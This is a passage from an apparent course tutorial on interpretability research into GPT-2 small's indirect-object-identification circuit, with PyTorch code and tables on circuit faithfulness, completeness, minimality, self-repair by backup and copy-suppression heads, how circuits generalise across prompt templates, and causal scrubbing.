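    def knock_out(z, hook):               # [batch, pos, head, d_head]
        mask = keep[hook.layer()][None, :, :, None]
        return torch.where(mask, z, means[hook.name])
    end = model.run_with_hooks(ioi, fwd_hooks=[(is_z, knock_out)])[:, -1]
    rows = torch.arange(len(end))
    return (end[rows, io] - end[rows, s]).mean().item()
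```

M is the whole model and C is the circuit. If the opening names are swapped, S1+1 is at position 3 instead of 5. Students should run each template and name order separately, then average the results.

Two checks catch most mistakes. First, F(M) should equal the model's ordinary logit difference. Second, knocking out every head should make the logits at END identical across all prompts, because information about the names can no longer reach that position.

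### Faithfulness

A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model, so F(M) − F(C) should be close to zero. Wang and colleagues report a gap of 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference.

That implies a logit difference of 3.10 for the circuit, but the paper's minimality results start from 2.62, or 74% of the full model's logit difference. A student who gets about 2.6 has matched one of the paper's figures and needn't assume there is a bug.

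Faithfulness alone is a weak test because the effects of leaving out helpful and harmful heads can cancel out in the average. Wang and colleagues also tried a naive circuit of 13 heads, without the backup, negative and fuzzy heads, and it was about as faithful as the full circuit.

The test also leaves all the MLPs and every route between the kept heads intact. It can show that these heads are enough, given the MLPs, but not that information moves between the heads as the table describes. Variengien gives this as one reason the circuit did worse on a later test that checks individual paths.

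### Completeness

Suppose a model has two identical circuits and needs only one of them to get the answer right. Either circuit alone is faithful, but an explanation that lists only one is incomplete. After the listed circuit is knocked out, the model still gets the answer right by using the other circuit, which the explanation omits.

Completeness turns this into a test. For any set K of heads in the circuit, removing K should affect the circuit and the whole model similarly:

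```
incompleteness(K) = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |
```

In the code, these are `F(C & ~K)` and `F(M & ~K)`. There are 2²⁶ possible sets, about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. Ten random sets and each class of heads gave small scores. They then built sets one head at a time to make the score as large as possible, and reached scores of up to 3.09.

The circuit fails this harder test, with a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The faithfulness result was also 87%, but here a high percentage is a worse result. One of the sets found consists of heads 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2. These heads come from three classes, so the failure doesn't point to a particular missing part.

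The naive circuit did much worse on random sets and whole classes, so the additional heads improved the explanation. But the head-by-head search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

Students who implement the search should follow the paper's text rather than its pseudocode. The text describes choosing heads to maximise the incompleteness score, but the formula in the pseudocode selects the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score and doesn't use the full model.

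### Minimality

A minimal circuit contains no idle heads. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads such that removing v as well makes a clear difference:

```
minimality(v, K) = | F(C without K and v) − F(C without K) |
```

The set K matters because another head may do the same job as the one being removed. For example, removing head 3.0 might change little while the other duplicate-token heads are still present. Students can use the sets below to replicate the paper's chart. The scores are percentages of 3.56, calculated from the paper's published values.

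| Heads tested | Removed first (K) | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Nothing for 9.9; 9.9 for 10.0; both for 9.6 | 9.9: 10%, 10.0: 10%, 9.6: 6% |
| Negative name movers | The other negative head | 10.7: 26%, 11.10: 22% |
| S-inhibition | The other three | 8.10: 22%, 7.9: 19%, 8.6: 17%, 7.3: 5% |
| Induction 5.5 and 6.9 | The other three induction heads | 5.5: 32%, 6.9: 14% |
| Induction 5.8 and 5.9 | Both negative heads | 5.9: 21%, 5.8: 7% |
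| Duplicate-token | The other two | 0.1: 37%, 0.10: 30%, 3.0: 13% |
| Previous-token | The other one | 4.11: 27%, 2.2: 12% |
| Six backup heads, in the order shown | Name movers and earlier heads in this row | 10.10: 6%, 10.6: 6%, 10.2: 4%, 10.1: 3%, 11.2: 12%, 9.7: 4% |
| Backup 9.0 and 11.9 | The remaining name movers, backup heads and negative heads | 1% each |

Every head reaches at least 1%, which Wang and colleagues count as a nontrivial effect. This threshold is low, since heads 9.0 and 11.9 meet it even though their removal changes the logit difference by only 0.04. Head 9.9 scores only 10% despite its large direct effect, partly because other heads compensate when it is removed.

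The score ignores the direction of the change. When heads 9.9 and 10.0 have already been removed, removing head 9.6 as well raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, so this name mover passes the test because the circuit performs better without it. Students should plot the signed change next to the absolute one.

In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván use a toy model to show a problem with testing nodes one at a time. Node A gives the right answer alone, and two other nodes always add +1 and −1, which cancel out. Removing just one of these two makes the answer wrong, so both count as necessary, but removing them together changes nothing. They argue that a minimality test should therefore remove groups of nodes as well as single ones.

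The same toy model shows a flaw in the completeness test. A circuit made of A and the −1 node fails the test but passes once the −1 node is deleted, so a circuit can count as "incomplete" because it contains too much. A student who finds a large incompleteness score should try removing heads as well as adding them.

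## When other heads take over from ablated ones

When Wang and colleagues knocked out GPT-2 small's three name mover heads (9.9, 9.6 and 10.0), the logit difference fell by only 5%, though direct logit attribution suggests that the model should fail on the Mary and John sentence without them. In the TransformerLens notebook, head 9.9 alone contributes 2.99 of an average logit difference of 3.55, so removing it should leave about 0.56, and removing the other two as well should leave even less.

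Researchers call this self-repair because later components make up for part of what the ablated heads contributed. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a head does little in the intact model.

### Measuring the gap

A head's direct effect is the amount it writes towards the answer at END. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and its replacement writes nothing towards the answer. Attribution then predicts a drop of 0.5. If the score actually falls by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair, as Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it:

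```
self-repair = actual change − predicted change
            = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3
```

To find where the 0.3 came from, a student measures every head's direct effect before and after the ablation. The code below does this for the three name movers, using `ioi`, `io`, `s`, `is_z` and the ABC averages `means` from the circuit code in the previous section:

```
movers = [(9, 9), (9, 6), (10, 0)]
U = (model.W_U[:, io] - model.W_U[:, s]).T       # [batch, d_model]

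def measure(removed, scale=None):
    z_end, norm = {}, {}

    def cut(z, hook):                     # [batch, pos, head, d_head]
        for layer, head in removed:
            if layer == hook.layer():
                z[:, -1, head] = means[hook.name][-1, head]
        z_end[hook.layer()] = z[:, -1].clone()
        return z

    def save_scale(x, hook):
        norm["scale"] = x[:, -1].clone()

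    end = model.run_with_hooks(ioi, fwd_hooks=[
        (is_z, cut), ("ln_final.hook_scale", save_scale)])[:, -1]
    scale = norm["scale"] if scale is None else scale
    direct = torch.stack([
        (torch.einsum("bhd,hdm,bm->bh", z_end[l], model.W_O[l], U)
         / scale).mean(0) for l in range(12)])
    rows = torch.arange(len(end))
    return (end[rows, io] - end[rows, s]).mean(), direct, scale

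before, d0, scale = measure([])
after,  d1, _     = measure(movers, scale)
change    = d1 - d0                       # [layer, head]
predicted = sum(change[l, h] for l, h in movers)
repair    = (after - before) - predicted
```

The second call reuses the original layer-norm scale, so `change` contains only changes in the heads' outputs. Any self-repair that the later heads don't account for came from the MLPs or layer norm.

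Apart from the ablated heads, rows 0 to 9 of `change` should be zero, because ablating a head can't affect other heads in its own layer or earlier ones. Two of the eight published backup name movers, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9, so the ablation doesn't change their outputs. They don't take over from the ablated heads, though they may help produce "Mary".

The same check distinguishes self-repair from ordinary redundancy. Induction heads 1.4 and 1.10 in ARENA's two-layer model are an example of redundancy, since they do similar work but can't respond to each other.

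### Backup name movers

After knocking out the name movers, Wang and colleagues repeated path patching to the logits to see which heads now produced the answer. They kept the eight with an effect above 2% that had no other role in the circuit, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resemble ordinary name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, while 11.2 favours "John". Head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit.

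Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backup heads at their original outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond to the removal, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is better evidence than the rise in direct effect because it shows that the model's answer depended on the backup heads' response.

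The published list of eight backup heads is probably not the best one. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how much more their removal mattered once the name movers were gone. Freezing the top eight in this ranking caused a drop of 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the published eight. The team calls the backup heads "dormant", but they had a direct effect of 0.57 in the intact model, so as a group they were already helping.

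Rushing and Nanda also found backup heads copying names in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the heads began copying names on the Mary and John task too. The backup heads therefore seem able to copy names as the name movers do, and something in the name movers' output normally keeps them from doing so.

Wang and colleagues guessed that other heads take over because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so favours models that can work without them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, although it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

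McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how every later layer's direct effect changed. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace lost ones. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later attention layers and MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost score.

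Some of that 70% came from MLPs that had been lowering the score of the model's top prediction and now lowered it less. The same thing happens in GPT-2 small, where two attention heads lower the score of "Mary".

### Copy suppression in heads 10.7 and 11.10

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what these negative name movers do. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the model more likely to predict "war".

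In the Mary and John sentence, heads 9.6 and 9.9 write " Mary" at END. Head 10.7 then attends to " Mary" and lowers its logit. Without the name movers, the model predicts " Mary" less strongly at that point, so 10.7 has less to suppress. In Rushing and Nanda's numerical example, one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Removing the first component also removes the response, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than the 1 that attribution predicts.

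The evidence for copy suppression in head 10.7 is strong. McDougall and colleagues checked the head's weights across GPT-2's vocabulary, much as students check for copying and matching in the induction exercises. For 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token made it one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most. For 95.7%, a query made from the predicted token matched that token's own key better than any other key. When they removed everything the head does on web text except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

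This also explains why 10.7 has a fairly high induction score. On a repeated random block, earlier heads predict the next token, and 10.7 attends to that token's first copy, just as an induction head would. It then lowers the token's logit instead of raising it.

McDougall and colleagues measured each component's share of the self-repair by dividing the increase in its direct effect by the total increase across all later components. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39%, and much of the rest came from backup heads. When a name mover writes a name, 10.7 attends to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name mover reverses both changes, each of which raises the logit difference.

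The backup heads are less well understood. McDougall and colleagues removed the " Mary" direction from the change that reached the later heads' queries, and most backup heads responded much as before. These heads must therefore be responding to something else in the name movers' output, which the researchers did not identify.

The ablation results for 10.7 can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues found that its effect on the logit difference became positive after the knockout. If 10.7 had simply stopped suppressing " Mary", the effect would have risen only to zero, so it was probably suppressing " John" more than " Mary". Ablating 10.7 itself also understates its importance, because " Mary" then remains strongly predicted and 11.10 suppresses it more.

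### Layer norm and erasure neurons

Self-repair can occur even when no later head or MLP responds. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the final layer norm divides it by a smaller number, S′ instead of S, and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda give the resulting change in a token's logit, shown here with invented numbers for an original logit of 15, a predicted change of −0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02:

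```
actual change = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × predicted change
              = 0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.5)
              = −0.21
```

A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the predicted drop. The effect on the logit difference is much smaller, because the amount being rescaled is about 3.56 instead of 15, and 2% of 3.56 is 0.07.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text, usually over a million tokens. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. In many layers, the repair from layer norm averaged around 30% of the head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values. Elsewhere they describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a fraction of a different quantity.

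Layer norm doesn't explain most of the importance that backup heads in GPT-2 small gain when the name movers are removed. When Gong and colleagues fixed the layer-norm scales at their original values, about 80% of that gain remained.

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to individual MLP neurons that partly cancel an earlier head's output and cancel less once that head is ablated. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Both the neurons responsible and the amount of repair varied from prompt to prompt, and on some tokens the score rose after the ablation. The researchers concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single mechanistic explanation.

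### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that later heads were already counteracting the earlier ones before ablation, and that ablation reduces the output they counteract. Words like "backup" and "repair" suggest instead that later heads switch on when earlier ones fail. If the paper is right, the later heads' response should depend on how much the intervention changes the earlier head's output.

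To measure that distance, they pair each prompt with a twin in which the two names trade places. A dose of +1 leaves the head's output unchanged, −1 replaces it with its output on the twin, and 0 is the midpoint. For an activation a on the original prompt and a′ on the twin, a replacement value v has this dose:

```
m = (a + a′) / 2
dose = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)
```

Suppose a head's activation is 6 on the original prompt and 2 on its twin, and its average over some reference set is 5:

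| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 |
| Average over the reference set | 5 | +0.5 |
| Midpoint of the pair | 4 | 0 |
| Value from the twin | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

In this example, replacing the head's output with its average leaves half of the signal in place, while replacing it with zero pushes the output well past its value for the opposite answer. A student might describe both replacements as "removing the head".

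Ahmad and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 300 pairs of prompts, applying the same dose to heads 9.6 and 9.9 together. At each dose, they measured how much a later head contributed to the right answer by replacing its output with the one it had on the twin in the unmodified model. They then fitted a straight line:

```
contribution = own + γ × dose
```

The researchers call a head with a negative γ a counterweight. It contributes more as the dose falls. The plot is a straight line if the head responds steadily, but it would be flat at first and then rise if the head switched on only once the name movers had lost their signal.

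| Head | γ | Passed their test |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | −0.035 | No |
| 11.9 | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | −0.012 | No |
| 10.1 | −0.004 | No |

Seven of the ten heads had a clear slope and a roughly straight response, and all seven were counterweights. One of them, 11.6, appears in the paper as a backup name mover but isn't among the 26 heads of the published circuit. The response of 11.10 was curved, apparently because 10.7 was changing as well. When the researchers applied the dose to 10.7 too, the response of 11.10 was nearly straight and almost four times as steep.

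These results fit copy suppression well, since the strongest counterweight by far is head 10.7. They are less convincing for the backup heads, whose slopes are small. The midpoint keeps whatever a name mover's outputs on the two prompts share, including any signal that it has copied a name. If backup heads respond to such a signal, no dose on this scale would reveal it. McDougall and colleagues found that most backup heads don't depend on the " Mary" direction, which leaves this possibility open. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't rule out components that do almost nothing in the intact model and activate only under ablation.

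The test's results also depend on how it is set up. When the researchers instead took the later head's replacement output from a run on the twin with the dose also applied, all ten heads passed. Leaving out the +1 dose made two of the later heads fail and head 8.10 pass, even though a layer-8 head can't respond to a change in layer 9.

The results support a gradual response but don't establish that it is exactly linear. In GPT-2 small, the lines predicted the responses at doses of +½ and −½ well, but these doses lie between ones used in the fit. In the study's main experiments, on true-or-false questions in four larger models, a curve predicted the responses at such doses better than a straight line did. Gong and colleagues also found a gradual response, in which removing more of the name movers made the backup heads contribute more.

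### Which ablations produce the effect

All the usual kinds of ablation can produce self-repair. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages, Gong and colleagues used zeros, and McGrath and colleagues used values from other prompts. The size of the effect depends on the replacement.

Zero ablation is the hardest kind to interpret because it changes the size of the residual stream most. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation made layer norm amplify the remaining contributions on every token they examined. Replacing the head's output with an average had this effect on 98.75% of tokens, and replacing it with values from other text on 90.66%. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been increasing it.

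Replacing a head's output with an average can give a different dose on every prompt. When the average came from a balanced set of prompts, the typical dose for heads 9.6 and 9.9 was close to 0. But the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1, where Ahmad and colleagues had fitted their lines, for 40% of the pairs with head 9.6 and 8% with head 9.9. These doses don't carry over directly to the ABC averages in the code above, which come from prompts with three different names.

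Values from other prompts vary even more. If half the replacement prompts share the original's answer and half have the opposite one, the dose will be near +1 or −1, more or less at random. McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacements per prompt and still found substantial variation.

Activation patching has the same problem, because it lets later components respond. Restoring head 9.9's clean output makes head 10.7 suppress " Mary" more, so the recovery can understate how strongly 9.9 writes " Mary". Path patching from 9.9 to the final residual stream avoids this by freezing the other heads.

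### What to report instead of a single number

The earlier course page from arena-in-12-weeks tells students that the model "self-repairs under intervention". This is a fair description of the outcome, but it doesn't say which components changed or by how much. The results from Gong and colleagues show what a fuller report could include:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Original logit difference | 2.57 |
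| Name movers removed | 2.29 |
| Name movers removed, backup heads held at their original outputs | About 1.72 |
| Backup heads' direct effect, before and after | 0.57 and 1.68 |

A student should add the predicted drop and the changes in heads 10.7 and 11.10, which the code above provides. The student should also state the replacement values, the prompts they came from, and whether layer norm was free to change. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing layer norm. Running the experiment with layer norm frozen and again with it free shows how much of the gap comes from rescaling.

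Self-repair varies so much between prompts that the student should also report its spread. To express self-repair as a share of the predicted drop, the student should average each over the prompts and then divide the averages, as with the recovery formula.

The drop predicted from attribution measures what the name movers write in the intact model, and the actual drop measures how much worse the model does without them. Reporting both helps a student avoid concluding from the actual 5% drop alone that the name movers hardly matter, or from the predicted drop alone that the model can't answer "Mary" without them.

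## What happens when the prompt template changes

Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads on sentences from 15 templates. To see how far the circuit holds beyond those sentences, a student can change one feature of the prompt at a time and follow four steps:

1. Check that the full model still prefers the right name on the new prompts.
2. Run the old circuit on the new prompts, with averages from matching ABC prompts, and compare its logit difference with the full model's.
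3. Search for a circuit again, using only the new prompts.
4. Compare its heads and edges with those of the old circuit.

Step 4 needs a baseline, because a search rarely returns exactly the same edges twice. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish resampling variance, which comes from drawing a new batch of similar prompts, from rephrasing variance, which comes from new wording. For the baseline, a student should also repeat the search on a fresh sample of the original prompts.

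### Repeating the correct name

The proposed algorithm discards any name that occurs twice, so it should fail if both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that repeats the correct name. The running example would become "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary had a good day. John gave a drink to". As a control, they repeated the subject instead, so "John" would appear three times and "Mary" once.

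| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the correct name | Prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Subject repeated again | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Correct name repeated | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence alone doesn't cause the errors. The model depends on detecting repeats, as the circuit suggests. But it still ranked the correct name higher on more than three quarters of the adversarial prompts, which an algorithm that discards both names can't explain. Wang and colleagues also saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second mention of the correct name, but didn't work out the implications. They acknowledged that someone could have found such simple examples without knowing the circuit.

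### A circuit that does better than the model

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the published circuit by itself on similar prompts in which the correct name appears twice (DoubleIO) or three times (TripleIO). On 200 prompts of each kind, the full model did worse than on ordinary prompts, but the isolated circuit was right almost every time. Faithfulness, here the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, was far above 1. This is a bad result because a faithful circuit should also reproduce the model's mistakes.

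The paper calls the cause "S2 Hacking" and traces it to the knockout procedure. The published circuit keeps the duplicate-token and induction heads only at S2, the second "John", whereas in the full model they also run at the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, every head's output at the second "Mary" is an average over prompts in which no name repeats. The circuit therefore has no signal that "Mary" is a repeat, and the S-inhibition heads steer attention only away from "John".

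A student can test this explanation with the circuit code from the assembly exercise. In the longer sentence above, the second "Mary" is at position 10, the second "John" at 16 and END at 20:

```
early, prev = circuit[10], circuit[5]
longer = {20: circuit[14], 16: early, 5: prev}  # published circuit
both   = {**longer, 10: early, 3: prev}         # also detects "Mary"
```

The masks now need 21 positions instead of 15. If the explanation is right, `both` should give a lower logit difference than `longer`, closer to the full model's. If only END moves and the early heads stay at position 10, the circuit would detect the repeated "Mary" and miss the repeated "John", which should push the answer towards "John". The ABC prompts also need a new name in the added sentence, because repeating one of their names would add a repeat signal to the averages.

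When the researchers searched for circuits on the new prompts, they recovered every head in the original circuit. The edges overlapped with those of the original by 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. So the model seems to use the same heads with some additional connections, even though the published algorithm doesn't describe what it does on these prompts.

The circuit's output can also differ from the model's without any change to the names. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched ordinary IOI prompts for the worst cases and found some on which the two outputs differed greatly. Several involved romantic contexts. A student who varies only the names and their order would miss these cases.

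### Testing each circuit on other variants

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran the search separately on several versions of the task, then tested each circuit on the other versions. The accuracies below are for GPT-2 small.

| Variant | Change to the Mary and John sentence | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | None | Mary | 98.8% |
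| BABA | Opens with "John and Mary" | Mary | 99.6% |
| Passive | Ends with "John was given drink by" | Mary | 94.8% |
| Three names | Adds Sam to the opening, and both John and Mary give the drink | Sam | 60.8% |
| Filler | Adds "Mary was talking on the phone" before John gives the drink | Mary | 68.4% |
| Letters | The names become "Person X" and "Person Y", X repeats, and the prompt ends in "Person" | Y | 99.8% |

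The filler prompt repeats the correct name, as the adversarial prompts do, which probably explains the model's low accuracy on it. In the passive version, Mary is the giver rather than the indirect object, but her name is still the one that doesn't repeat.

Rai and colleagues searched with EAP-IG, a form of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. Each circuit kept the top 5% of GPT-2's 32,491 edges, or about 1,600. They measured faithfulness with this formula, where m is the logit difference:

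```
faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)
```

This is the recovery formula from the patching exercises, applied to a circuit. The "empty" circuit takes all its values from a prompt with a new name in place of the repeated one, so it serves as the corrupted run. A score above 1 means the circuit has a larger logit difference than the model, and a score below 0 means it does worse than the empty circuit. These scores aren't comparable with the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported, since their test subtracted no baseline and left all the MLPs in place.

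Each row below is a circuit, and each column is a set of prompts used to test the circuits. Bold marks a circuit tested on its own variant.

| Found on | ABBA | BABA | Passive | Three names | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | **0.59** | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| BABA | 0.55 | **0.85** | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Passive | 0.35 | 0.72 | **0.52** | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Three names | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 | **0.56** | 0.72 |
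| Filler | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 | **0.56** |

Comparing the numbers within a column shows how well a circuit transfers. On BABA prompts, the ABBA circuit scores 0.52 and BABA's own circuit scores 0.85, a shortfall of 0.33. On ABBA prompts, the BABA circuit falls only 0.04 short of ABBA's own. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall was larger than they would expect from resampling the test prompts. They compared seven pairs of IOI variants in GPT-2. Six pairs transferred in only one direction, and one, names and letters, transferred in neither. They suggest that a one-way transfer means either that one mechanism includes the other or that two different mechanisms partly overlap.

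The search method is another possible cause. The BABA circuit scores 0.85 on passive prompts, while the circuit found on those prompts scores only 0.52, so the search evidently missed a better circuit of about the same size. A transferred circuit could also score low because the search on its original variant was poor. When Rai and colleagues patched each edge directly instead of estimating its effect, every circuit scored at least 0.87 on its own variant. The difference between the name orders remained, though, with the ABBA circuit scoring 0.54 on BABA prompts and the BABA circuit scoring 0.93 on ABBA prompts.

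Pooling the two name orders can hide this difference. In the EAP-IG results, the circuit found on a pooled set scored 0.73 on that set, 0.76 on BABA prompts, and 0.40 on ABBA prompts. Every circuit's score on the pooled set was within 0.03 of its score on BABA, so the pooled score is a poor measure of performance on ABBA. Students should report the two orders separately.

### One circuit or several

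These results could mean that GPT-2 uses one circuit, in which the same heads pass on the same kinds of information and only some of the routes and strengths vary. They could also mean that it uses several circuits, which researchers merge when they average over mixed prompts. Wu and colleagues favour the second reading. They found a circuit for each prompt separately in GPT-2 small, and the circuits grouped by template on IOI and two other tasks. They argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in endless ways.

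A circuit with high faithfulness can still be a combination of several circuits. Rai and colleagues mixed IOI prompts with an equal number of repeated lists of names, which the model has to continue. In GPT-2, the circuit found on the lists alone had a faithfulness score of −0.47 on IOI, and the IOI circuit scored 0.24 on the lists. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.63 on both. Of its edges, 39% appeared in the IOI circuit but not the list circuit, and 32% appeared in the list circuit but not the IOI circuit, so it was mostly the two circuits combined.

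Low overlap doesn't show that the model uses several circuits, either. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports faithful circuits for the same task that share few components, so two searches can return different circuits even when the model's computation hasn't changed. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. In GPT-2, overlap averaged 0.57 between circuits for prompt variants that differed in name order or voice. For reference, they also compared circuits found on two halves of the same variant's data, and the overlap was 0.58. Changing the name order or voice therefore altered the edges little more than resampling the data would.

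Names and letters overlapped by only 0.30, which makes this pair the best candidate for separate mechanisms. Induction heads could predict a letter directly at END because the letter prompt ends in "Person", which has already appeared three times, but they can't predict "Mary" this way.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt instead of averaging across prompts. For each attention head, they looked for the earlier outputs, and the directions within those outputs, that caused the head to attend where it did. The GPT-2 circuits fell into two groups, ABBA and BABA, with no clear subgroups for the 15 wordings. Wording mattered more in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size.

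Both groups used head 9.9, but the signals it received differed. In the BABA example, four heads marked the correct name with a feature that an AI model labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 wrote the same feature at END. In the ABBA example, where the correct name comes first, the labels described more general cues about parallel structure. Franco and colleagues call these automatic labels suggestive rather than conclusive.

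This is good evidence that GPT-2 treats the two orders differently, but the difference doesn't require two circuits. Kissane and colleagues had already found that the position signal depends on whether the repeated name comes before or after "and". One signal with opposite values for the two orders could explain why the inputs to head 9.9 pointed in roughly opposite directions. It explains the two groups of circuits less well, because Franco and colleagues grouped them by which directions the heads used, and reversing the signal's sign wouldn't change that grouping.

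How much a circuit changes between prompts also depends on which parts of the model one counts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied larger models on IOI and five other tasks. When they counted heads and whole MLPs, 88.6% of the components in a typical prompt's circuit belonged to a common set for the task. When they counted individual MLP neurons, only 3.9% did. However, removing another task's circuit of heads and MLPs did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, so these larger components were not specific to one task. Finding the same heads across prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model uses one mechanism for all of them.

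In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for what paraphrases have in common by averaging gradients over several wordings of each prompt and keeping the main directions that remained. The ten heads they ranked highest in GPT-2 small all belonged to the known IOI circuit. This supports the idea that the paraphrases share a core circuit, but the method filters out differences between them, so it can't show how much their circuits differ.

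Exchanging signals between variants is a more direct test. Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition outputs from prompts with the opening names reversed, which lowered the logit difference to −0.99. If the name movers couldn't use the position signal from the other name order, only the token signal would have remained, and the difference would have been about 1. The lower value favours one shared position signal over two unrelated ones.

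A student can try the same exchange between active and passive prompts. The S-inhibition heads write at END, so the prompts can differ in length. If both variants use the same signals, the active prompt's logit difference should barely change when the patched outputs come from a passive prompt with the same names in the same order, and it should become negative when they come from one with the opening names reversed. If the signals are unrelated, both patches should weaken the preference for "Mary" by a similar amount.

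## Testing both explanations with causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once, whereas exchanging signals between two prompts tests one link in it. Researchers swap every activation that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, then check whether the model still performs well. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced the method in December 2022. Redwood's researchers soon applied it to both classroom circuits, and both explanations did much worse than their reputations suggested.

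### The algorithm

A hypothesis has three parts, according to Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*: a graph of the model's computation, a smaller graph of the proposed explanation, and a map that matches each node of the explanation to a node of the model. For the Mary and John sentence, a simple hypothesis would allow these swaps:

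| Activation | What it supposedly represents | Where a replacement may come from |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers' output | The answer | Any prompt with the same answer |
| S-inhibition heads' output | Which name repeats, and where it first appeared | Any prompt that matches on both |
| Other heads' output at END | Nothing relevant | Any prompt |

The algorithm starts at the model's output and works backwards:

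1. Pick a reference prompt at random.
2. For each input that matters under the hypothesis, pick a random prompt on which the explanation gives the same value as on the reference prompt. Compute the input for that prompt by repeating steps 2 to 4, with the new prompt as the reference.
3. Take all the node's other inputs from one more random prompt.
4. Compute the node from this mixture.

Suppose the name movers' output comes from a prompt about Mary and Tom, in which Tom repeats. The S-inhibition signal can then come from another prompt in which Tom repeats in the same place. A single run can therefore combine many prompts. In Redwood's test of a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, one run used up to 51 inputs. The scrubbed score is the model's average score over many such runs.

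The tests on induction and indirect object identification were simpler. Activations on important paths came from the original text, and all others came from one other text, as in the path patching method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. These tests check where information travels but not what it means, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the name movers copy names.

Redwood's researchers replace activations with values from other inputs to test whether an activation carries relevant information, not whether the model could do without the component. *Causal scrubbing*, the appendix to their announcement, describes a model that normally uses modules M1 and M2 but falls back on M3 when M2 outputs zero. Zeroing M2 would make it look irrelevant. Giving it a value from another input would disrupt the model's output and show that M2 matters.

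### Loss recovered

The induction study appears to have used the same two-layer, eight-head model, with induction heads 1.5 and 1.6, that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later used to test path patching. The researchers measured the model's loss on web text only at positions that follow tokens for which induction tends to help.

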